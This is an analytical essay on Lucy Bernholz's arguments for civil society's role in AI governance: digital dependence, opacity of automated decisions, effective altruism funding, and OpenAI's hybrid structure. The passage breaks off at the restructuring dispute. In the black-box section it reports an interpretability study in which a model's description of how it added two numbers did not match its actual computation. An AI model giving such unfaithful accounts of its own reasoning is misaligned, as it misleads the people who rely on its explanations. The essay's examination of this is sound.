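# Lucy Bernholz's arguments for civil society's role in AI governance

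## Civil society as a check on companies and governments

Lucy Bernholz is a historian and scholar of philanthropy who studies how digital technology affects nonprofits, foundations and less formal groups. She argues that these groups should help set limits on what AI companies build and what governments do with it, and that this matters more than choosing AI products for their own offices. Her position grew out of a belief, which she held well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, that people in a democracy need somewhere to act together that neither companies nor governments control. She thinks they have been losing that space to digital systems that companies own.

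### Her work

In 2014 Bernholz founded the Digital Civil Society Lab at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society (PACS), shortly after the press published Edward Snowden's documents on American government surveillance. In *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society*, Bernholz (2024) recalls that other university centres were studying digital technology in government or industry, and that hers was the first philanthropy centre to focus on civil society. She directed the Lab until it closed in 2024. Her World Economic Forum author profile, *Lucy Bernholz*, lists earlier books including *Creating Philanthropic Capital Markets* (2004) and the co-edited *Philanthropy in Democratic Societies* (2016).

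Bernholz's best-known work is the Blueprint, an annual forecast for people who work in foundations and nonprofits. It ran for sixteen editions from 2010 and had nearly 10,000 regular readers by the end. Each edition is named for the coming year, so Blueprint 2024 came out in December 2023. The notice of the last edition, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society* (2025), is dated 14 January 2025. Between editions she wrote *How We Give Now*, a book about how people who are not rich give, and came to think "philanthropy" was a poor word for most of what they do.

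In Blueprint 2025, Bernholz announced that she would not continue the series as before. Long COVID had disabled her and reduced how much she could work, and the Lab no longer existed, but the reason she gave when stopping was political. She finished the text two weeks after the November 2024 presidential election and told readers in civil society not to continue their old work in their old ways. She applied this advice to her own series and suggested that somebody else should probably write whatever came next.

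Little of her writing since then is easy to find. In August 2026, the newest item on her Chronicle of Philanthropy author page, *Lucy Bernholz*, was her list of buzzwords for 2025, and the page still described her as director of the Lab. Her fullest statements on AI therefore date from December 2023 and January 2025, and her descriptions of AI's abilities apply to much weaker systems than those of late 2026. Her argument about civil society has aged better because it depends on who owns the systems.

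### What she counts as civil society

Civil society is, roughly, all the ways people act together for shared purposes outside government and business. Many people use the term to mean registered charities, and use "philanthropy" to mean foundations. Bernholz has worked against both habits since the first Blueprint. In *Philanthropy and Digital Civil Society* (Blueprint 2024), Bernholz (2023) compares them to discussing space travel and mentioning only NASA. She includes unions, loan circles, protesters, groups that organise by encrypted chat, and mutual-aid networks, in which neighbours help one another without going through a charity.

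Much of the data on American giving comes from the tax returns that nonprofits file. Those returns leave out parts of civil society, such as neighbourhood groups that deliver food. Bernholz warned in December 2023 that anyone who trains an AI system on the returns builds the omission into the system.

Bernholz uses "digital civil society" to mean civil society under present conditions. Her Stanford seminar covered action *with* digital tools, such as the phones people use to organise a march and the devices police use to track those phones. It also covered action *on* digital systems, such as gathering around a hashtag, and action *about* them, such as campaigning for net neutrality. By Blueprint 2025 she had concluded that the word "digital" was redundant, and she titled an essay "All civil society is digital civil society".

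Bernholz uses "civil society" inconsistently. In one passage of Blueprint 2024 the term is purely descriptive, and the list of things that now make up civil society includes "dark money", political spending whose donors stay hidden. A few pages later it refers to "community-driven, pluralistic alternatives" to what governments mandate and markets supply, a description that hardly fits dark money. This second sense covers only the parts of the sector she admires. The inconsistency would be minor if she only wanted to describe the sector, but she also wants it to act as a check on companies and governments.

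### Why it has to be independent

The job comes from her picture of democracy, which in Blueprint 2025 is a stool with three legs: markets, governments and civil society. Her complaint there is that the public can no longer tell the legs apart, for instance when a commercial enterprise borrows a nonprofit structure to look trustworthy (OpenAI is her example). Laid out in steps, which is not how she writes it, the argument runs:

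1. A democracy needs organised people who can push back against both governments and companies.
2. Civil society earns its separate existence by serving purposes, and people, that the other two sectors do not serve.
3. Groups that rely on companies and governments for their means of acting can push back against them only weakly, or not at all.
4. So civil society has to be independent of both.

Bernholz takes the first step of her argument from political theory and does not defend it at length. In *Reimagining Philanthropy*, a series of five essays for the Chronicle, Bernholz (2020) states as a law of history that democracies fall when people have no space outside markets and government in which to gather, speak and care for each other, but she gives no examples. Still, few democratic theorists would dispute the milder claim that such a space makes abuses of power harder.

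For the second step, Bernholz writes in Blueprint 2025 that if the third sector did not serve different purposes in different ways, "it wouldn't be necessary". This is plausible, but it supports only the sector's difference from companies and governments, not its independence from them. A food bank may rent its warehouse from a property company and take a grant from the city, and still do something neither would do. Its dependence on them becomes a problem when it wants to oppose one of them. Her argument therefore depends mainly on the third step.

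In 2020 Bernholz called the independence of nonprofits a myth, drawing on the sociologist Elisabeth Clemens's history of American nonprofits and government. She describes most nonprofits as undercapitalised corporations, many of which depend on government contracts, and says big foundations owe their size to a tax code that lets private fortunes accumulate. The sector is legally distinct because of rules about money, which require a public benefit and stop insiders from enriching themselves. Those rules took shape before organisations stored their information on computers owned by others. In Blueprint 2025 she proposes extending the same logic to data, so that a nonprofit would have to govern its records for its mission as it already governs its funds.

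### The digital dependence argument

Bernholz had been making the case for the third step for years before 2020. In Blueprint 2024, she writes that the series has focused for the past decade on what digital dependence does to civil society. She made the case briefly in the fourth of the 2020 essays, published on 15 September. Commercial ownership and government surveillance of digital systems, she wrote, reduce the idea of an independent civic space "to a farce". She asked readers to picture the work of every nonprofit, foundation and protest group in the country as a few folders on hard drives belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a handful of others. In Blueprint 2024 she described the groups as tenants on those drives, and in Blueprint 2025 she described each as "but a folder in their filing cabinet". Her reasoning hardly changes across the three texts.

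Suppose a small group helps migrants with asylum claims. It keeps a spreadsheet of each client's name, address, country of origin and next appointment, and stores it with a commercial cloud company.

Bernholz's argument starts from the claim, in Blueprint 2025, that an organisation's documents and databases do more than reveal things about it: "they are your organization". The migrant group has little besides its files, some desks and its reputation. Anyone who reads the files learns who its clients are and where they sleep, and probably which lawyers and churches it works with.

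The file sits on a server that the group does not own and could not inspect. The same is true for anyone who uses such a service.

The vendor's rules therefore determine who else may see the file. The group may have promised its clients never to share their details with immigration authorities, but that promise does not bind the cloud company, which responds to law enforcement demands according to its own policies. A court could also order the group to hand over a paper list, but the group would receive that order itself and could fight it. When the file is on a vendor's server, the choice of whether to fight may fall to a company that has never met the clients and perhaps sells software to the same government.

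The last step in the argument is that control over data gives power. Clients who fear the list stay away, and the group hesitates to sue the immigration agency or join a campaign against the vendor's contracts with it. This can happen even if nobody opens the file. In 2020 Bernholz added a version of the argument about money, in which companies give nonprofits free software and donations, and nonprofits that accept a cable company's gifts become reluctant to press for municipal broadband.

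The first two steps of the argument are solid. The third holds for ordinary cloud storage but weakens when a group encrypts its files and keeps the keys, since a vendor can hand over only what it can read. Bernholz herself cites Signal, the encrypted messaging service run by a nonprofit, as a model of what civil society can build. She also reports that groups working on the most contested issues, such as those defending abortion providers and journalists, already limit the data they collect and delete what they no longer need. After the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, she urged other nonprofits in a Chronicle of Philanthropy article to take online security as seriously. If some groups can protect themselves this way, then some are less dependent than others, and her 2020 claim that "there is nothing independent in this scenario" goes too far.

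The fourth step has the least evidence. Neither the 2020 essay nor the matching pages of Blueprint 2025 name a nonprofit that dropped a lawsuit or softened a campaign because of where it kept its files. In 2020 Bernholz wrote that civil society "cannot function as a counterweight" to governments and corporations, given its dependence. Blueprint 2025 improves on this by saying that these dependencies "diminish" its ability to do so. The first claim is hard to reconcile with her own examples, since the American Civil Liberties Union has spent decades fighting for civil liberties in digital spaces while presumably relying on digital tools such as email. The second claim is believable and enough for her purposes, because even a weakened check on power is a concern.

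### What AI adds

In December 2023 Bernholz told nonprofits that any information they typed into ChatGPT or a similar commercial system "becomes the property of the system". A nonprofit that enters a donor's name and address to draft a fundraising letter, she wrote, has given that information to OpenAI and Microsoft. She no longer made predictions, but said that her prediction for 2024 would have been that a donor would sue a nonprofit over such a leak. In January 2025 she went further, telling readers that their vendors had "likely already" used their documents and databases to train AI systems without their knowledge.

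Both claims concern contracts and what companies do under them, but Bernholz quotes no contract to support either. They also fail to distinguish between storing data, training on it and owning it, which a contract can treat separately. A company may store a client list without having the right to train a model on it, or have the right to train on it without owning it. Terms can also differ between vendors, between free and paid accounts, and from year to year. So neither claim should count as established, either for when she wrote or for now. In Blueprint 2024, she advises reading the terms and conditions, which is the sensible response to both claims.

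Even if both claims were false, the dependence argument would still hold, because it rests only on storage and control. If the training claim were true, it would add a new kind of harm. A police demand for the migrant group's list is a single event that somebody might contest. Training would happen without any such demand, and deleting the spreadsheet afterwards might not undo it.

AI use has spread through the sector, but not very deeply. The Johnson Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy* cites a 2025 survey of 215 foundation leaders by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, in which 81% of foundations reported some use of AI but only 4% reported using it systematically across the organisation. These figures cover foundations, which are richer than most of the groups Bernholz has in mind, and measure use rather than dependence. But the low rate of systematic use suggests that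 in 2025 most foundations still had time to decide on what terms they would use AI.

### A divided civil society

The argument so far assumes that an independent civil society would check the powerful. One objection is that civil society is varied and not reliably democratic, since it includes both groups that defend the right to protest and groups that draft laws against protest.

Bernholz argues that some of the threats to civil society come from within it. In Blueprint 2024, she counts 269 anti-protest bills that legislators in 45 US states considered, 15 of which became law, alongside campaigns to ban books and restrict school curricula. She traces much of this legislation to think tanks, including the Heritage Foundation and the Manhattan Institute, which are also nonprofits, and notes that philanthropy funds both sides. "The battleground for civil society is civil society," she concludes.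 She also criticises established nonprofits and their lobbyists for fighting to preserve their own place and "not for democracy or democratic values".

Bridgespan's *The Changing Role of Civil Society in the United States* reports that over recent decades, growing private wealth increased the influence of donors while unions and other mass-membership organisations lost strength. It is doubtful that a civil society dependent on large donors can act as a check on the markets that made them rich. Bernholz's hostility to big philanthropy suggests that she would agree.

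Her line about the battleground is a good description, but as a reply it concedes the objection. What remains of her claim that civil society checks power on democracy's behalf depends on which of her two usages of "civil society" she means. If the term covers only pluralistic, community-driven groups, civil society is democratic by definition, and we learn nothing from the claim about the organisations that actually exist. If it covers everyone on the battleground, including dark money, the claim does not hold in general.

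Bernholz would do better to defend civil society as a space without promising that the groups in it will act well. People need freedom of association and assembly, and private means of exercising it, whether or not a given group uses them well. That argument supports protecting the Heritage Foundation's files as much as the migrant group's. She may not like this, since Blueprint 2025 openly calls for opposing the incoming Trump administration, and she treats as attacks on democracy some campaigns that their supporters would describe as ordinary lawmaking by elected legislatures. The argument is still the strongest part of her premise, and it gives good reason to worry about who controls the servers.

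Bernholz's three-legged stool argument gives less support to her larger aim of having civil society help decide how AI is built and used. A right to organise does not establish which organisations a legislature or company should listen to, or whom those organisations represent. For that, she needs a separate argument about particular groups and the people they answer to.

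## Why she says current AI conflicts with democratic participation

Concern about who controls the servers applies to any cloud product. In December 2023 Bernholz added a charge against AI in particular: nobody could square the systems then on sale with democratic norms of transparency and explainability. If she is right, civil society has a reason to press for limits on AI that goes beyond protecting its own files. Bernholz makes the charge in one paragraph of Blueprint 2024, and it is close to a formal argument already:

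- Premise 1: In a democracy, the people make the decisions.
- Premise 2: People can see, explain and contest those decisions.
- Premise 3: Current AI systems meet neither standard.
- Conclusion: Current AI systems conflict with democratic governance.

A few pages earlier she puts the conclusion more strongly, writing of "the antidemocratic nature of AI in its current forms".

The first two premises are about government, so they don't apply to a chatbot that suggests recipes. It governs nobody, and the public has no right to contest its suggestions. At most, the argument shows that AI is antidemocratic when it makes or shapes decisions the public is entitled to control, such as those about benefits, policing or immigration. The first premise is also too strict, because in a representative democracy the people decide very little directly. They elect legislators, who write rules for officials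 to apply. On a fair reading, Bernholz is asking that someone answerable to the public make the decision.

### A refused housing benefit

If a city refuses a tenant's application for help with the rent using software that merely applies published limits on income and rent, the software may satisfy Bernholz's standards better than a tired caseworker would. Elected officials set the limits, the tenant can check the arithmetic, and an appeals officer can redo it by hand.

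A model trained on old case files, by contrast, might give the tenant a high score for likely fraud because her file resembles files that investigators once flagged. No legislator chose how much a recent change of address should count against her. A caseworker who sees only the score will probably defer to it, so the decision is the caseworker's in name only. The letter cannot give the tenant a reason she could rebut, because the only explanation is that her file resembled others.

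Blueprint 2024 lists questions for nonprofits to ask about cases like this. Do the people affected know that a public body is using AI? Can they opt out? Who owns the system, and can anyone explain it? What can people do if the AI's output goes against them? Most of these questions concern the agency's conduct more than the model's inner workings, so the answers could differ between two cities using the same software.

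In January 2025 Bernholz expected the incoming Trump administration's drive for efficiency to greatly increase government use of "faulty, yet unaccountable, automated systems". That June, ProPublica reported that a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency had written an AI tool to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The tool valued some small contracts at $34 million each. This is an example of what she feared, though one tool does not establish a large increase.

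### The black box

Bernholz does not believe companies that say they cannot explain their products. In December 2023 she wrote that the people who build the systems "know what's going on" and that blaming a "black box" is a convenient way for them to avoid responsibility.

This is mistaken as a description of large language models. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets billions of numerical weights that nobody chose individually, and working out from those weights why a model gave a particular answer is a hard research problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the most detailed attempts. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its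 answer, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn at school. They reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

So the developers' ignorance is largely real, and her charge of bad faith is too broad. But this strengthens her third premise, because a court could order a company to disclose reasons it was hiding, though not reasons that nobody has. Asking the model to explain its answer does not solve the problem, since the addition example shows that a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model produced the answer. If a city put such an explanation in its letter, the tenant could end up contesting something that played no part in her refusal.

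Developers may be unable to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but they know what data they collected, what they trained the model to do, and how often it failed in tests. They can use the claim that AI is a black box as an excuse to withhold all of this, as Bernholz suspects.

Many systems that governments use are also much simpler than a language model and are secret only by choice. When Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities, the state at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued and obtained the formula. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the state's use of it violated due process.

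### Officials are opaque too

Nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain either, and people often make up the reasons for their choices afterwards. Democracies have accepted this because the law requires officials to give reasons that fit the rules and the evidence, rather than a causal history of their thinking, and lets applicants appeal to someone who can review the file afresh. If the tenant gets both the reasons and the appeal, it is not obvious why it should matter that a model made the first decision.

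This shows that opacity alone doesn't make AI undemocratic, but Bernholz's worry remains, mainly because of scale. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people on one caseload, while errors in a single model can harm every applicant in a country in the same way, and each applicant sees only one refusal. But a model is easier to test than a person. An auditor can submit the same file a thousand times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a caseworker. Whether this helps the tenant depends on whether anyone outside the agency is allowed to run the test.

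European law already requires some explanation of automated decisions. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and in many cases lets people demand that a human step in. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result. The court said a complex formula would not be enough.

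Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits the tenant's case more closely. If a public body bases a seriously harmful decision on the output of a "high-risk" system, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The tenant would address her demand to the city, which used the model, not to the company that built it.

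But the article creates no new way to appeal. It was due to apply only from 2 August 2026, and it depends on the Act's rules for classifying high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for uses like this one. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

Rights like these limit the third premise. A city that had to give the tenant a real explanation could not rely on a score that nobody understands. It would have to use a simpler model, or have a caseworker decide on grounds they could state and defend. Bernholz's argument then becomes a case for such rights, and for keeping opaque models out of these decisions until people can enforce those rights. She comes close to saying this in Blueprint 2024, where she warns that without democratic control of the tools, society will be left with "ill-fitting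 means of recourse".

### When bots take part

Explanation and appeal address the second premise better than the first, which requires that people make the decisions. In December 2023 Bernholz wrote that automated systems were already making decisions by dealing with one another, and that this had "effectively removed people" from the process. She added that bots negotiating with bots may cut a company's overheads but do nothing for democratic practice.

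Two companies' purchasing programs can negotiate with each other without harming democracy, as long as someone set their limits and can undo the result. An eviction would be different if a landlord's software filed the claim and a court's software approved it, because the tenant would have nobody to persuade. Bernholz doesn't name any public decision of this kind.

In *Civil society and AI Bots*, a blog post of 30 September 2024, Bernholz noted that people were making bots of themselves, some to make sense of their own work and some to be reachable at all hours. She asked what a group should do when somebody wants to send their bot to a community gathering in their place. She had no answer yet, and invited organisations with a policy on this to share it.

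The answer surely depends on what the gathering is for. At a briefing, a bot that takes notes does little harm, apart from putting everyone's remarks on another company's server. But tenants deciding on a rent strike need to know how many of their neighbours will really withhold the rent, and a bot cannot make a promise that its owner will feel bound by. Somebody who is ill or works nights may have no other way to take part, and that matters. Still, a phone call or a proxy vote would often serve them as well, without leaving the others unsure who is in the room.

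Stanford University Press published the book the post had announced in July 2025, as planned. *AI and Assembly: Coming Together and Apart in a Datafied World* is edited by Toussaint Nothias of New York University and Bernholz. Nothias and Bernholz (2025) and their contributors argue that AI threatens free assembly by clustering people without their consent, amplifying social biases and strengthening authoritarian surveillance.

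The refused tenant's case shows how clustering might work. A model has grouped her with thousands of others whose files look alike. People normally form groups to act together, but the members of a risk category cannot, because they do not know they are in it.

The book also follows people who organised in response, including US communities that audited algorithms, activists in East Africa who called for biometric data to be protected, and rideshare drivers in London who campaigned for fair pay. Tawana Petty wrote the prologue, and Nothias and Bernholz wrote the introduction. Ashley Lee wrote "Algorithmic Violence", and Lisa Garbe, Daniel Mwesigwa and Nothias wrote "From Threat to Advocacy". Danaë Metaxa and Deborah Raji wrote "A Tale of Two Audits", and Noopur Raval wrote "Thinking Alternately, from Elsewhere". Bernholz wrote the chapter "Machine-Made".

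The remaining chapter, Michael Hamilton's *Illusions of Agency?* (2025), deals directly with bots. Hamilton finds it too crude to compare platforms with places where people already meet, such as shopping malls and libraries, as advocates of a right to assemble online have tended to do. He argues that these comparisons miss the differences between kinds of participant and the algorithms that order online spaces. He considers chatbots that interact with people in online assemblies, and the prospect of AI-generated astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). He writes that both raise questions about authenticity and agency that the case law on assembly has never adequately addressed.

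Legislators face a similar problem with email. Gordon Whitman, a community organiser, warned in *A.I. Could Prove Disastrous for Democracy. How Can Philanthropy Prepare?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023) that humans would have to compete with bots to influence government. He cited an experiment in which, he wrote, policymakers could not tell emails written by ChatGPT from those written by people.

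The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran that experiment in 2020 with GPT-3, an older model. They sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 state legislators, and the reply rate for machine-written emails was less than two percentage points lower than for human-written ones. Reply rates do not show what the legislators believed about the senders. Still, a letter-writing campaign has force because of the number of people behind it, and language models have made that number easy to fake.

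People who gather in person worry instead that somebody will identify them. Blueprint 2024 tells housing nonprofits to ask whether AI-powered cameras and door codes are watching residents or keeping them from meeting. In January 2025 Bernholz warned that a passer-by in Meta's "facial recognition-capable" glasses might be reading your entire online identity. She overstated what the glasses could do. Two Harvard students had produced the effect in 2024 by feeding video from the glasses into a separate face-search service, though the risk to a protester may be much the same.

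Government surveillance gives more cause for concern. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* describes a 2025 report by Unwanted Witness, a digital rights organisation, on seven countries in East and Southern Africa. Unwanted Witness accuses their governments of using surveillance technology and spyware to suppress civil society and journalists. Governments in Uganda, Rwanda and Zimbabwe often present "smart city" projects as a way to fight crime, but according to the report these work as mass surveillance. Such a system can keep people away from a rally if they expect it to identify them, even if it can't do so correctly.

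### Fakes and doubt

People contesting a decision also need evidence that others will believe, and Bernholz thinks AI is making such evidence harder to find. Blueprint 2024 repeated an estimate that "AI-generated junk" would come to make up more than 90 percent of internet content in 2025. Little evidence supported the figure. Nina Schick, who writes about deepfakes, had suggested in January 2023 that AI might generate 90 percent of online content by 2025.

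The forecast was wrong. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, classified 65,000 English-language web articles and found that AI had written about half of the new ones by May 2025, a share that had levelled off over the previous year. Ahrefs, another such firm, examined 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025 and found some AI-generated text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Both firms relied on automated detectors, which make mistakes, and neither measured how much of the text was junk. Their figures still show a great deal of machine writing less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

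By Blueprint 2025, Bernholz's focus had shifted from the number of fakes to their effect on trust. She adopted the term "deep doubt" from the technology site Ars Technica. It covers both using fake images and dismissing a real, incriminating recording as AI. Legal scholars had called the advantage such dismissals give the guilty the "liar's dividend". Bernholz also writes that civil society, her own sector, plays a bigger part in disinformation "than anyone wants to admit".

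The liar's dividend has better support than the 90 percent forecast. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report evidence from several studies that politicians may gain public support by falsely claiming that real scandals are fake. In the underlying experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, the effect appeared when people read about a scandal but not when they watched a video of it. The video result is reassuring because deepfakes ought to undermine video evidence most, but it may be out of date, since Schiff and colleagues ran the experiments before convincing fake video became cheap to make.

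### AI that helps people deliberate

In January 2025, Bernholz argued that AI "isn't going to help us out of the mess we're in" because the digital infrastructure that makes it possible had already helped to destroy an informed public. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not rule out uses of AI that could widen participation. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), a report on Uganda by a regional technology-policy organisation, says AI may enhance democratic participation but warns that some tools can suppress assembly and association.

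Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, tested one such use and published the results in *Science* in October 2024. They put people in the UK into small groups, gave each group a contested political question, and had every member write down an opinion. A language model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner. Members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

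In all, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people recruited to resemble the UK population.

This should interest Bernholz because Blueprint 2024 names citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people deliberate with a facilitator, among the innovations that could renew democracy. But the result is modest, because the human mediators were ordinary participants rather than trained facilitators, the system did not check whether what members wrote was true, and no law or budget depended on what a group agreed.

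The experiment meets her two standards fairly well. People supplied the opinions, saw the statement and could object to it. But they could not see why one draft was chosen over the others, which matters because whoever runs the system could bias the drafts towards a favoured outcome in every assembly that used it. A council adopting the method could address much of this problem by publishing all the drafts and letting members vote on them directly.

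## Who sets the rules for AI now

Whoever controls an AI system can shape what other people decide with it, in a citizens' assembly or anywhere else. In December 2023, Bernholz thought the companies building these systems were largely writing their own rules, with help from a narrow group of donors. Blueprint 2024 describes corporate leaders and federal officials "summiting" and "conferencing" together and publicly agreeing that regulation was a good idea, but none of this had produced "anything beyond voluntary promises by companies".

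Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made the best-known promises in July 2023. They told the White House they would test new models before release and share information about risks. Bernholz's account was slightly out of date when it appeared, because on 30 October 2023 President Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

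Some binding law now exists. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A California law signed that September requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bernholz's assessment is therefore too bleak for late 2026, though California still lets each company write its own framework.

Bernholz also complained about the vocabulary in *What does open mean?* (2023), a blog post discussing the AI Alliance, which Meta, IBM and others had just launched to promote open models. Effective altruists talked about "safety" and feared the destruction of humanity, she wrote, while the Alliance talked about "open" and "responsible" AI and seemed mainly to fear Google and Microsoft. Few of these words were defined well enough for an outsider to compare companies' claims. This matters for self-regulation, because nobody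 can show that a company has broken a promise to be "responsible" if the company never defined the word.

### Warnings of catastrophe

Blueprint 2024 describes many industry warnings about existential harm, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction, as self-serving. Bernholz lists three purposes that they serve:

- They suggest that the industry cares, when it may simply want to shape the regulations.
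- They distract from present harms by pointing to a possible future, which the people giving the warnings are themselves building.
- They stop the public from seeing that futures other than the industry's are possible.

In a blog post of 20 November 2023, Bernholz explained the third with a Thanksgiving dinner, though she admitted it was not the best metaphor. If the plan is to have turkey on Thursday, somebody has to buy one now and cook it, and there will be turkey on Thursday whatever else happens. If the plan is to keep all the guests fed until Thursday, nobody might buy a turkey at all. In the same way, she argued, people who start from a distant, all-powerful AI and work backwards come to treat today's development as the only possible route.

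A warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it, so none of this shows how dangerous AI is. Some warnings also came from people with no products to sell. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That request suggests the signatories could imagine a future different from the industry's.

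Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Bernholz's claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Bernholz's claim about the public. She was also worried that regulators and scholars, who have limited time and budgets, would be distracted, but the experiments did not test them.

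### The funders and their fellows

Bernholz also criticised effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and was an early large funder of work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, an EA-oriented funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, used the Horizon Institute to pay for policy fellows in the US Senate and regulatory agencies. She drew on an October 2023 Politico investigation, which found that many federal staff working on AI policy had received EA money or had worked for EA-funded organisations. She added that some of Open Philanthropy's staff were involved with, or married to, executives at companies that stood to benefit from the regulation effective altruists favoured.

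In a July 2023 post, Bernholz complained that a small group with "a very specific worldview" was shaping AI policy for everybody else, and that people harmed by existing AI systems got less attention as a result. She compared the group's method with the way the Koch brothers built support for libertarian ideas, by paying for scholarships, fellowships and academic centres over several decades.

Bernholz extends the complaint to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. She asks "which humans" have these values, and says that only critics seem to raise the question. That is unfair to alignment researchers, some of whom had written years earlier about whose values a system should follow. It is still a good question to ask a company, because a system can follow its developer's intentions perfectly and serve the public badly.

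Fellowships are a route to influence, since a fellow in a Senate office may draft questions for a hearing or explain a bill to a senator who has no other expert to ask. But Bernholz does not identify a provision that a fellow wrote, or compare offices with and without fellows. If these funders had captured policy in 2023, they did not control it for long. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of its thirty members focused on safety, while the rest had come to talk about growth.

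### Counting the organisations

To find out how far EA reached, Bernholz built a database with help from a student, Brenna Blake. They started from two hypotheses, described in *AI Civil Society Database*. The first was that hundreds of new organisations were working on "safe" or "trustworthy" AI, but that a small, closely connected group of people was behind them. The second was that unusually many of these organisations were hybrids, which combine nonprofit and commercial entities.

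The researchers searched news articles and the websites of organisations and funders, mostly between July and November 2023. They included organisations that claimed to be developing or researching tools to make AI "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical". They did not look for organisations in Russia or China, because translation was difficult, and they left out any organisation without a website.

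The search found 167 organisations, of which 16 had explicit connections to effective altruism (EA). That is 9.6%, which Bernholz rounds to 10%. Among the 66 that were clearly nonprofits with philanthropic funding, she says the share connected to EA funders "jumps to 25 percent". If all 16 are among those 66, the share is 24.2%, and it rises only because the second calculation leaves out 101 companies, university laboratories and other bodies.

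The 16 probably do not all belong among the 66, though. Blueprint 2024 says the database includes Anthropic, whose early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of EA's biggest donors, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy. If Anthropic does not count as explicitly connected, the test must be quite narrow, and the true number of links is probably higher than 16.

Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of influence, because it gives a volunteer group the same weight as a foundation-backed institute with a hundred staff. Bernholz notes that the same people can fill several roles at several EA organisations, which makes the movement look bigger than it is. The count could also understate influence, since one well-placed organisation may matter more than fifty obscure ones. The rule about websites is an odd choice for Bernholz, who criticises others for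 overlooking informal groups.

The database shows that effective altruism was a substantial presence among nonprofits working on AI in 2023, and that most organisations in the field had no explicit link to it. To show that the movement dominated rule-making, Bernholz would need to trace budgets, meetings and the text of bills. Her evidence about the fellowships is incomplete, but it is more useful for this purpose than her percentages.

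### Hybrids and the nonprofit halo

In Bernholz's usage, a hybrid is a single name that covers a nonprofit, a commercial enterprise and a set of research partnerships. Its money is a mixture of grants and investments, often from the same donors. In Blueprint 2024 she offers four possible reasons for setting up an AI organisation this way:

1. Nobody knows which business model will work for "safe AI", so the founders are hedging their bets.
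2. The founders plan to make money, and a nonprofit connection gives them a "halo" of trust.
3. They want to keep some information inside the company and publish the rest through the nonprofit.
4. Several structures together are harder for outsiders to see into and hold to account.

Bernholz leaves out a more generous reason for choosing a nonprofit structure: founders may want to limit their own power. A nonprofit board that owes nothing to investors could, in principle, stop a company from releasing something dangerous. OpenAI gave this as its reason, and its history is the best available test of the idea.

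In January 2025 Bernholz accused OpenAI of being a "basic commercial" enterprise that had taken on a nonprofit structure to appear virtuous. This gets the order of events wrong. Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025) recounts that OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations and became a "capped profit" hybrid in 2019. The nonprofit controlled the new company and was to receive anything investors earned above a fixed limit. A better version of her charge is that OpenAI kept its virtuous image after it had started to behave like an ordinary company.

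OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power once, on 17 November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, attributes his return to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. The survey suggests that the company may already have moved far from its original commitments.

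Bernholz reached a similar view within days. She wrote on her blog on 30 November that the board had done what its founders set it up to do, and "I guess no one thought they'd actually do" it. In her view, nonprofit governance was too weak to outweigh the interests of investors. She was equally annoyed with her own sector, which had said almost nothing. It seemed to regard OpenAI as just another commercial firm, although OpenAI was still legally a nonprofit and by then worth $86 billion.

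### The fight over OpenAI's restructuring

That silence soon ended when OpenAI began to explore structures that would weaken or abolish the nonprofit's control. Charities, civil-rights groups, labour advocates and foundations formed a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which has more than 60 member organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They wanted to know whether assets donated for the public's benefit would still be used for that purpose.

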